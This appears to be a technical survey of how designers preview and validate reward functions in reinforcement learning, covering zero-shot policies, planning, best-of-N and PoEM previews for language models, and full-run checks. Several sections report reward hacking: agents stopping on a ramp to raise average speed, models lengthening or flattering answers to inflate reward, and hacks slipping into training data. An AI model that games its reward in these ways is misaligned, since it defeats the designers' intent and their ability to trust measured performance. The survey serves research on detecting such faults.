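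TD-JEPA can struggle when rewards are sparse. It finds the task vector by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of learned features. When fewer than 1% of transitions have any reward, features unrelated to the goal can match the few rewarded states by chance and get some weight. The fitted reward then differs only slightly between the goal and its surroundings, and the agent may get stuck. To address this, Nakshbandi and colleagues added a pre-training penalty that concentrates each state's feature vector in fewer entries. The change took one extra line of code and raised success on the ant-maze navigation tasks by 13 to 18 percentage points.

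In reward design, the ranking of the candidates matters more than their scores. Suppose full training would give success rates of 90% under reward A and 70% under reward B. If the zero-shot policy for A reaches 60% of its fully trained rate and the one for B reaches 95%, they will succeed 54% and 67% of the time, and the designer will choose B. The designer can check for this problem by training fully on four or five varied candidates and comparing the resulting ranking with the zero-shot one.

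### The dependence on data

Zero-shot policies can only use what the recorded data contain. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) demonstrated this by removing every leftward action from a maze dataset and asking agents to reach two goals. The standard forward-backward method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A version that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data reached both by combining the remaining moves. Overestimation also increased as the dataset became smaller or less varied, with predicted values rising even though the policies earned little reward.

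Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard method produced many negative values for the product of F and B, and others that were far too large. The product represents a number of visits, so it should never be negative, and a designer can check whether it is. Jeen's kind of correction reduced the errors but didn't remove them. Zheng and colleagues instead estimate future values only from actions in the data and train the policy to imitate the better ones. Their method was the best or close to the best in their tests. Making the standard networks larger did not help.

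Training the same policy for longer may not repair a weak representation. Jeen pre-trained models on a small random dataset and then continued training on a full one. After 250,000 learning steps, these models were no better than models trained from scratch. Continued training with new environment steps did not consistently improve performance either. A designer who discovers gaps in the data should therefore plan to repeat the pre-training.

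Pre-training requires collecting data and training the networks. Nakshbandi and colleagues used 1 to 3 million environment steps for each group of tasks. A single BIRD candidate on Meta-World uses 1 million, so if environment steps are the main constraint, pre-training could produce a saving by about the fourth revision. If computing time is the main constraint, the saving starts later, because the networks have to learn many policies at once. Pre-training that takes as long as 20 ordinary runs would save time from the 21st revision. In a search of 40 candidates where the designer still trains on four finalists, pre-training has to take less than the 36 runs it replaces.

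### Rewards that share a task vector

Even with perfect data, one representation would not be equally good for all rewards. There are far more possible rewards than a vector of 50 numbers can distinguish, so different rewards must share the same vector and therefore the same policy. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the best policy for a shared vector maximises the average of the rewards that share it, weighted by how likely each reward is.

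Suppose two equally likely rewards share a task vector. One gives 4 points for touching a shelf and the other takes away 2. Their average is +1, so the shared policy will touch the shelf even when the designer has written the penalty. In reward design, this is most likely to affect small corrections. A designer who notices an exploit might add a suitable penalty in a few states but see the same behaviour again, because the representation can't express the penalty and the task vector hardly changes.

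Which rewards should share a vector depends on which rewards the designer is likely to write. Ollivier shows that successor features implicitly assume that the reward in each state is unrelated to the reward in every other state. Real rewards are often smooth, like closeness to a button, or zero everywhere except at a goal, and the best features for these cases are different. Training on a mixture of reward types lowers the risk of suiting the designer's reward badly, but a fixed-size representation that gives more room to one type has less for the others. Di Ventura and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a small grid where they could calculate every error exactly. The methods they compared had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources.

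With successor features, a designer can check for this problem before looking at any behaviour. The task vector defines a fitted reward, the weighted sum of the features. The policy is optimising a different reward from the written one if the fitted reward correlates poorly with the written reward on a varied set of states, or is positive where the designer wrote a penalty. In either case, the designer should retrain on the written reward instead of rejecting it.

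### Planning instead of training

A planner chooses actions without a trained policy. In model-predictive control, the planner simulates possible short sequences of actions, picks the sequence with the highest reward, carries out its first action, and then plans again from the new state. The planner uses the reward function only to score the simulated sequences, so a revised reward takes effect at the next step.

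Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used this to let people change a robot's behaviour by talking to it. GPT-4 first expands an instruction such as "sit down" into a detailed description of the movement. It then turns the description into code that sets the targets and weights of ready-made reward terms. A term might measure the gap between the robot's height and a target height, and the reward is

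−(weight₁ × size of gap₁ + weight₂ × size of gap₂ + …)

MuJoCo MPC, a planner built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, finds the movement in real time. The person watches the result and can ask for a correction straight away.

In simulation, the system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks, nine with a four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a many-jointed hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 combined a fixed set of skills. The system also worked on a real robot arm. These results show that planning can produce varied behaviour from new rewards, but the tests didn't compare planning with policies trained on the same rewards.

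If a suitable simulator and planner already exist, planning needs almost no setup and can save time from the first revision. But the computer has to plan again in every attempt. At 50 actions per second, a 500-step attempt takes ten seconds in real time, so a hundred attempts take about 17 minutes. Training a policy for one of BIRD's Meta-World tasks takes about eight minutes. On tasks like these, planning is useful for watching a handful of attempts, but measuring a success rate precisely may be quicker with a trained policy. When training takes hours, planning is much faster for both.

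The simulator also has to run much faster than real time, since each action requires many simulated steps. *REvolve*'s driving setup, for example, would be far too slow. Without a fast simulator, the designer can train a world model, a network that predicts the next state from recorded data. If collecting the data and training the model took as much compute as five ordinary runs, planning would save compute from the sixth revision at the earliest. Jeen warns that learned simulators can be badly wrong outside their training data, and a planner may choose actions because the model's errors make them appear to lead to high reward.

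Planning can quickly expose some faults in a reward. For example, the faulty button reward gives a higher reward for hovering than for pressing, so every new plan would delay pressing, and the designer would see the arm hover within seconds.

Other faults take longer to appear than the period the planner covers. A trained policy might discover an exploit that takes five seconds to set up, but plans that cover one second won't show it. The short period also makes planning a poor test of sparse rewards, because the planner can't tell which plans are better when none of them reaches the goal. Even when the planned behaviour is right, PPO may not be able to learn it from the same reward. A robot that must act without an onboard planner still needs a trained policy, so the designer should fully train a policy on at least one candidate reward before making many more revisions.

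## Previewing a new reward for a language model

A designer can preview a new reward for a language model by sampling many answers from the current model, scoring each one with the new reward and reading the highest-scoring answers. This takes the place of a physics planner, which can't test a language model's reward. It takes minutes, while training on the reward can take days.

### How the training differs

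Here the policy is the language model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token. The reward usually comes once, at the end, for the whole answer. It comes either from a checker, which is a program that tests, for example, whether a maths answer is correct, or from a reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's choices between answers.

Training starts from a model that already writes well, called the reference model (not to be confused with the reference reward). To preserve its abilities, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

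average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) over answers the policy generates. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. As with any warm start, the fair measure of a reward is the gain over the starting model's score.

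### What a run costs

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that one run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 60 to 72 hours on four H200 GPUs, or 240 to 288 GPU-hours. Testing 40 candidate rewards with one run each would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or at least 100 days on that machine.

Training larger models takes far more compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final preference training and reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model, took about 97,000 GPU-hours. Across the Olmo 3 family, 91% to 93% of the compute for reinforcement learning went into development, including work on the reward. That is ten to 13 GPU-hours of development for each GPU-hour in a final run.

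Most of the training time goes into generating answers. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. In an earlier stage, calculating the rewards took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. A preview that scores stored answers saves nearly all of this time, although a large reward model takes longer to run than a checker.

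Shortening the runs is another option. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate on held-out maths problems:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ the starting rate, A the ceiling, Cₘ the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. Because the fit estimates the ceiling, it can identify a run that starts slowly but will later overtake the others. But Khatri and colleagues compared learning algorithms rather than rewards, and half of a long run still uses a lot of compute.

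### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

The easiest way to preview a reward model is to test it on answers that people have already graded. Its accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including maths, safety and factual accuracy. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model listed in the paper scored 84.1%.

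Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on several other tests, and the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. The benchmark predicted training results less well. They trained the same language model with PPO on each of 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

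Some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. They started from a different, though related, model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise designers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

*R-Align* (2026) also reports weak correlations, from 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. On one of these benchmarks, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that makes a strong correlation unlikely. A stricter score, which also checks the reasons a reward model writes for its choice, had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on that benchmark.

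In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training on a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the reward mainly by making answers longer, a fault that accuracy scores may not reveal. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter version.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the current policy is equally likely to write three answers, whose correct order from best to worst is A, B, C. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48, in the correct order. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, which swaps B and C. Training raises the probability of an answer according to how far its reward is above the average, which is 0.5 in both cases. A is 0.4 above average under the less accurate model but only 0.02 above under the accurate one,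 so the less accurate model pushes the policy towards A more strongly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the reward over the policy's own answers)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on training time rises tenfold. The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

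One experiment tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement. Five trained reward models ranked the policy's own answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time, and their rewards had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth used the true scores squeezed closer together, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance to 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

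After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy, which included accuracy on other models' answers, was 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have this fault, so the negative correlation does not justify preferring inaccurate rewards. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall. Algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the spread, should also reduce the effect of low variance.

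A designer can measure both properties by sampling a few answers to each training prompt and having someone rank some of them. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that even better versions of accuracy predict training results poorly. They trained four language models on 13 reward models each. Their version of accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average, because training will usually make that answer less likely anyway. It typically predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

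In the same work, Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. They compared a checker that gave half a point for each constraint with one that gave a point only when the answer met both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could leave it meeting only the easier one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. Counting how often the reference model meets each constraint takes a few minutes and shows whether this problem is likely. They also found cases where partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

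### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to each prompt and the designer keeps the one with the highest reward. The designer can reuse the same answers to test every candidate reward. Testing 40 candidates on 16 answers to each of 200 prompts therefore requires generating only 3,200 answers in total.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-N approaches the optimum of the penalised objective as N grows, and that its divergence from the reference model is at most

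ln N − (N − 1)/N

With 16 answers per prompt, the divergence is at most 1.8, and with 1,000 it is at most 5.9. To imitate a policy with a divergence of 10, the designer would need about 60,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-N therefore previews the early part of training better than the end.

How soon the two diverge depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) studies models that write code to draw pictures. It extrapolates from smaller samples to estimate that best-of-N would need about a million answers to match the gain from 1,000 steps of training. For maths, it cites figures of only 100 to 1,000 answers.

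Best-of-N also doesn't show how fast a policy will learn, because squeezing the scores together doesn't change which answer wins. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the mismatched reward models that gave poor results in PPO training were still good at picking answers.

Picking the top-scoring of N answers can also make a flawed reward look worse than the average answer would suggest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, warns that this selection can worsen reward hacking, which is a drawback in a finished product but useful in a preview. Suppose 10% of answers flatter the user and the reward overvalues flattery. About 81% of groups of 16 will contain at least one flattering answer, so the designer will see flattery in most of the winners. The designer can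 also compare the winners at N = 4, 16 and 64. If the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, the reward has a fault. However, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers will turn up in only about one in 625 groups of 16.

### Combining earlier policies

*PoEM* (Product of Experts Mixing; Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) goes further and predicts the policy that training on a new reward would produce. It does this by combining policies, called experts, from earlier training runs on other rewards.

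It relies on a known formula for the best possible policy under the penalised objective:

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. With β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

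Nobody can calculate Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. If an expert is the best policy for its reward, then

ln(expert(y | x) / reference(y | x)) = r(x, y) / β − ln Z(x)

so the log-ratio on the left equals the reward divided by β, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the log-ratios add up with the same weights:

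new policy ∝ reference × (expert₁ / reference)^α₁ × (expert₂ / reference)^α₂ × …

For example, suppose the answer to a borderline request must be a single token, either "Sure" or "Sorry". One expert was trained on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. The new reward is the helpfulness reward plus half the harmlessness reward.

| Policy | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Odds of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 1 |
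| Helpfulness expert | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Harmlessness expert | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |
| Combined policy | 57% | 43% | 4 × √(1/9) = 4/3 |

The rewards give the same result. With β = 1, the helpfulness reward must favour "Sure" by ln 4, or 1.39, and the harmlessness reward must favour "Sorry" by ln 9, or 2.20. The new reward favours "Sure" by 1.39 − 2.20/2 = 0.29, and e^0.29 is about 4/3. So perfect training on the new reward would reach the combined policy.

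For longer answers, PoEM applies the same calculation to each token, running the reference model and every expert on the text so far. This is an approximation, because the formula applies to whole answers. On three test rewards, correcting for the difference changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. Running all the models makes each answer slower to generate, which matters less for a preview than for a product.

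### Fitting the weights

A designer with a new reward usually doesn't know the weights, so PoEM estimates them by regression. It scores a small calibration set of answers with the new reward and calculates each expert's log-ratio on the same answers. It then subtracts the prompt's average from every value, which removes the unknown constant, and finds the weights that make the weighted sum of log-ratios best match the new reward, with a small penalty on large weights. If the designer still has the old reward functions, their scores can replace the log-ratios.

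In the two-token example, the request gives one equation, 1.39α₁ − 2.20α₂ = 0.29, which many pairs of weights satisfy. Suppose that on a second prompt both experts double the odds of "Sure" and the new reward is 1.04 higher for "Sure" than for the other token. This adds a second equation, 0.69α₁ + 0.69α₂ = 1.04, and the only solution to both is α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that about 100 prompts with four answers each were enough to recover nearly the same weights as their full set of 323 prompts. With 25 prompts, the combined policy achieved clearly less of the gain. Scoring 400 answers is quick even with a slow reward model. By comparison, one of their small training runs on maths generated and scored 51,200 answers.

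Many new rewards are not weighted sums of old ones. PoEM can still work if training on the new reward would change the model in ways the experts already have. To check this, it fits the weights on some of the calibration prompts and calculates a coverage score on the rest:

coverage = 1 − (squared error of the fitted reward) / (squared size of the new reward)

Both quantities are computed after subtracting each prompt's average from the values. A coverage of 1 means the experts' log-ratios reproduce the new reward exactly, and 0 means they do no better than giving all answers to a prompt the same score. If coverage is low, the designer should train on the reward or add an expert for it.

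Two results give some reason to expect the approach to cover rewards that are not weighted sums of the experts' rewards. The log-ratios of 20 experts varied along about half as many independent directions as their rewards did. In a separate set of ten experts trained on reward models, the other nine typically explained 88% of the variation in an expert's log-ratio but only 50% of the variation in its reward. The approach resembles successor features, except that the features come from earlier training instead of the designer.

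### How close the predictions came

Hamidieh and colleagues checked the predictions by training a policy on each target reward. They measured recovery, the share of the trained policy's reward gain that PoEM achieved.

The first tests used combinations of rewards on which the experts had trained. With experts trained on reward models, median recovery was between 78% and 108%. On all 11 combinations, PoEM's policy was closer in KL divergence to the trained policy than the reference model was.

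For comparison, they repeated some of the training with a second seed. These tests used rewards that simple programs can calculate, such as readability and variety of vocabulary. With experts trained by GRPO, PoEM's median error was 19% of the gain when it used the true weights and 28% when it used fitted ones. A second training run differed from the first by 12%. On the nine rewards with a second run, PoEM with the true weights had the same median error as that run, but the second run was closer on six. With experts trained by DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, the errors were about 20% for PoEM and 17% for a second run.

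These results required rescaling the averaged log-ratios. GRPO and DPO ignore the overall scale of a reward, so training on an average of two rewards moves the policy about as far as training on one. But averaging two unrelated log-ratios of equal size shrinks the result by a factor of 1.41. PoEM estimates this shrinkage from the log-ratios and reverses it without any training.

PoEM also predicted tradeoffs between behaviours. For three rewards that combined correctness with short answers on maths problems, its predictions were within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

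PoEM matched the trained policy's behaviour less accurately with DPO experts than with GRPO experts. The rewards still matched well, but with DPO experts PoEM was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was on only 13 of 32 combinations, compared with all 32 for GRPO experts. A designer who wants to read sample answers, and not just see a predicted score, should use experts that learned from their own answers.

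Rewards outside the basis (the set of experts) were harder to preview. Hamidieh and colleagues left out each of 50 experts in turn and predicted it from the others in its set. They counted a reward as covered if its score was above 0.3. No score reached 0.3 for experts trained on varied reward models, so the team split those rewards at the median of a modified score.

| Experts | Median recovery, covered | Median recovery, not covered |
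|---|---|---|
| GRPO, simple programs | 55% | 22% |
| DPO, simple programs | 69% | 29% |
| PPO, varied reward models | 60% | 43% |

They counted a prediction as a failure if it neither recovered at least half the gain nor came closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Only 3 of the 23 covered predictions failed, all with DPO experts, compared with 15 of the 27 others. A lack of coverage is therefore a useful warning, but the same threshold doesn't work for every set of experts. In another set, whose reward models largely agreed with one another, all the scores were below 0.12 and PoEM still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

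Even a covered prediction typically recovered little more than half the gain. If the share recovered differs between two candidate rewards, the better reward can get the lower predicted score, as with zero-shot policies. On the varied reward models, best-of-16 recovered 60% of the gain, compared with 56% for PoEM, but PoEM has the advantage of also estimating how the trained policy would behave.

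In the most practical test, PoEM used experts trained on five smaller reward models to predict the result of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same family. The prediction matched the full gain from training, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. The task was easier because the smaller models had learned from the same preference data as the large one. With nine experts based on other groups' reward models, PoEM recovered 60% of the gain, compared with 70% for best-of-16.

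### Limits of the preview

All the language models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the method works as well on much larger models, where it would save the most. The method also needs a basis that already exists, because training one specially delays any saving, as it does with stored policies.

Some developers may already have suitable experts. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each learned from more than ten specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. But such specialists are trained on different kinds of prompts, and they may not have the shared reference model that PoEM's formula requires. Hamidieh and colleagues trained each set of experts on the same prompts and varied only the reward.

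The formula also requires the KL penalty, because without it β is zero and the formula doesn't define a policy. Khatri and colleagues leave the penalty out, in line with other reports of large-scale training. PoEM may still give a useful approximation without the penalty, but its theory no longer supports the prediction.

Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, which are often what a designer most wants to see. Rare exploits are especially hard to predict. Suppose the reference model writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, β is 1, and the new reward gives the exploit 10 points more than every other answer. The formula multiplies the exploit's odds by about 22,000, so the best policy would use it in 69% of answers. A calibration set of 400 answers would contain the exploit only about 4% of the time. If it didn't, the fitted weights and the coverage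 score would be the same as if the exploit didn't exist. A good preview is therefore not evidence that reward hacking won't appear late in training.

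## Confirming the chosen reward with full training runs

During a full training run, the agent keeps searching for behaviour that earns more of the chosen reward, which doesn't happen in any quicker test. Quicker tests use recordings, samples or policies from earlier training, so they mostly cover behaviour that agents have already found. For example, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated EARS, which learns a reward from imagined trajectories, on 500 trajectories from agents training on the true reward, so nothing in that training pushed the agents towards behaviour that would expose faults in the learned reward.

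A test that takes little compute can also be too easy to pass. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that, during development of its search method, each candidate was checked to see whether it gave a scripted expert more reward than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates and was removed.

### Abrupt shifts in stronger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) studied what happens when more capable agents train on a flawed reward. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in highway traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each slightly different from the true reward. Four proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, four measured a goal by the wrong quantity,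 and one measured traffic speed only near the point where cars merge.

They then trained policies of different sizes, varying the number of network weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Larger policies tended to earn more proxy reward. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policies grew. On four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

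In one traffic task, a car has to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small policies merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while large ones stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping can earn a higher proxy reward. Suppose 19 cars on the highway travel at 20 metres per second, and a merging car would slow everyone to 18. Merging gives an average speed of 18, while staying on the ramp gives 19, because 19 cars travel at 20 and one at 0.

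The nine proxies were flawed on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the true rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, larger policies lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and they count as worse only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. The traffic result doesn't depend on such a choice, because a policy has clearly failed if a car never leaves the ramp.

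Longer training can have the same effect as a larger network. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too small a penalty for jerky movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues list what appears to be the same proxy as harmless in their comparison of network sizes, so a proxy that holds up with larger networks can still fail with longer training. In two other experiments, finer control over the cars and more infection testing in the simulated pandemic lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. A designer who watched only the training reward would not have noticed the true reward falling.

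A stronger agent can therefore exploit a reward that looked good in a short run or with a small network. This can happen even when the proxy reward agrees well with the task score. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 attempts, both very early in training and at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive, even for rewards that agents went on to exploit.

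### Evidence from newer models

Recent work on language models supports part of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using another language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest quality, measured by a separate reference model, but began to decline around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of training. A designer who tested this judge on a small policy would have seen steady improvement for most of the run. According to the paper, the curves don't show why the larger policies declined sooner. With a judge that gave only its verdict, larger policies simply did better.

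However, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which policy size made little difference to over-optimisation, or in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. *SpecBench* (2026), which gives coding agents long programming tasks, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although no model closed it. *SpecBench* tested models that were already trained, so its result is weak evidence about what happens when a strong model trains on a flawed reward. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated good programs from bad. A designer should likewise keep some measures out of the reward search and use them to check the chosen reward.

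Training on rewards seems to affect reward hacking more than general ability does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared only one pair of related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. It found substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had undergone more reinforcement learning.

Whether training leads to hacking can also depend on the starting model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), 1.2% of the examples used to prepare a model for reinforcement learning contained hacks. A stronger model had written them without being prompted to cheat, and a filter based only on the proxy reward let them through. *SimHack* (2026), which uses a few earlier training runs to predict when hacking will begin in a new one, found that a higher initial rate of hacking did not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Since counting hacks in the starting model is not enough to predict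 trouble, the safest test is a full run from the model that the designer intends to use.

### Rewards that fail new agents

A reward can work for the agent that trained alongside it and fail for a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on rewards learned from preferences. They first trained an agent on a reward model while the model learned from comparisons between short segments of the agent's behaviour. They then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from random weights, using the same algorithm.

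Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers trained every reward model on 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward. They varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of training, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 new agents per amount. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance but worsened that of the new agents.

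McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons cause this. An agent with more training soon runs well, so almost all of its segments show good running, and the reward model learns little about the clumsy movement every new agent starts with. The original agent probably escaped the problem because it learned to run under earlier versions of the reward.

They found a different cause in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of them. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and the reward model sometimes mistakenly gave places there a high value. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, which evened out such mistakes, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed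 about the same either way, so the difference could not be detected from their scores.

These tasks are simple, and the effect does not always occur. In another small grid, training the original agent for longer did not harm the new ones, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true reward increased. Hand-written rewards are also less likely to return arbitrary values in unfamiliar states. But a search with warm starts can produce the first kind of failure, because each revision only has to help a policy that already has the basic skills.

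Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran a similar check in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method corrects a flawed reward using preferences between attempts by the agent trained on it and those of a reference policy. They trained new policies on the repaired rewards for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, with three seeds each, and continued past the training length used during the repair. The new policies came close to the best possible performance on all three tasks. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the insulin policy got worse. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

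### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Retraining is an imperfect test, because a reward chosen by trial and error may suit only the algorithm used in the trials. As well as varying the discount factor in the food-and-water grid, Booth and colleagues varied the algorithm. They took 107 rewards that practitioners had written for the grid and trained agents on each with PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning. The highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings of the rewards was 0.25, for PPO and A2C, and the other five correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13.

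Some differences were extreme. Under one reward, DDQN agents avoided hunger for an average of 232,055 of the million training steps, while A2C agents averaged 107. The difference was still significant when the researchers repeated the test with 30 more runs.

The practitioners also tended to fit their rewards to their own setup. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier grids. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

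The figure of 15 out of 22 is probably somewhat high. "Clearly better" meant a gain of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per 200-step episode, and each earlier reward could achieve it with any of three algorithms. The score also covers all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores low even if the final policy is good. Still, the problem also occurs outside toy grids, since the humanoid rewards tuned for PPO and FastTD3 each worked badly with the other algorithm. Seo and colleagues add that the standard measure, return per episode, may not capture whether a policy is useful in practice.

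### What the score leaves out

Even a reward that trains well with every algorithm can produce unwanted behaviour. In a small rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched 257 clips from 22 tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the policy did the task (completion) and, on most clips, how closely its behaviour matched what they expected (naturalness).

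| Tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and score | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have opposite causes. On Assistax, people's ratings were too high because the arm often held a plausible pose and the video didn't show whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, the score was too high for upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A scripted policy that only rocked in place also scored well.

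The most serious example is a policy for scratching a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms, and enough to cause severe pain. The problem would be obvious in a log of the contact force but might not be visible in a video.

Both raters were authors of the paper, and they agreed less on naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than on completion (0.83). A larger group might judge some clips differently. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings, so policies that appear to succeed can also look unnatural.

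A vision-language model is a poor substitute for people at this stage. It was least accurate on the highest-scoring policies, which are the ones a designer would choose between at the end of a search. On a scale from 0 to 1, its completion ratings for these policies differed from the score by an average of 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### A checking procedure

These failures suggest how to use the few full runs that a designer can afford:

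1. Before training, write down the task score, the limits the policy must respect, such as a maximum force, and at least one measure that the search never used.
2. Train five policies from random weights with five different seeds. Use an empty replay buffer and the final algorithm, network size and training length. For a language model, start from the model that will be used in the end.
3. Evaluate each policy at about 20 evenly spaced points, as BIRD does, recording its return under the chosen reward alongside the task score and the other measures.
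4. Continue one of the runs to twice the planned length.
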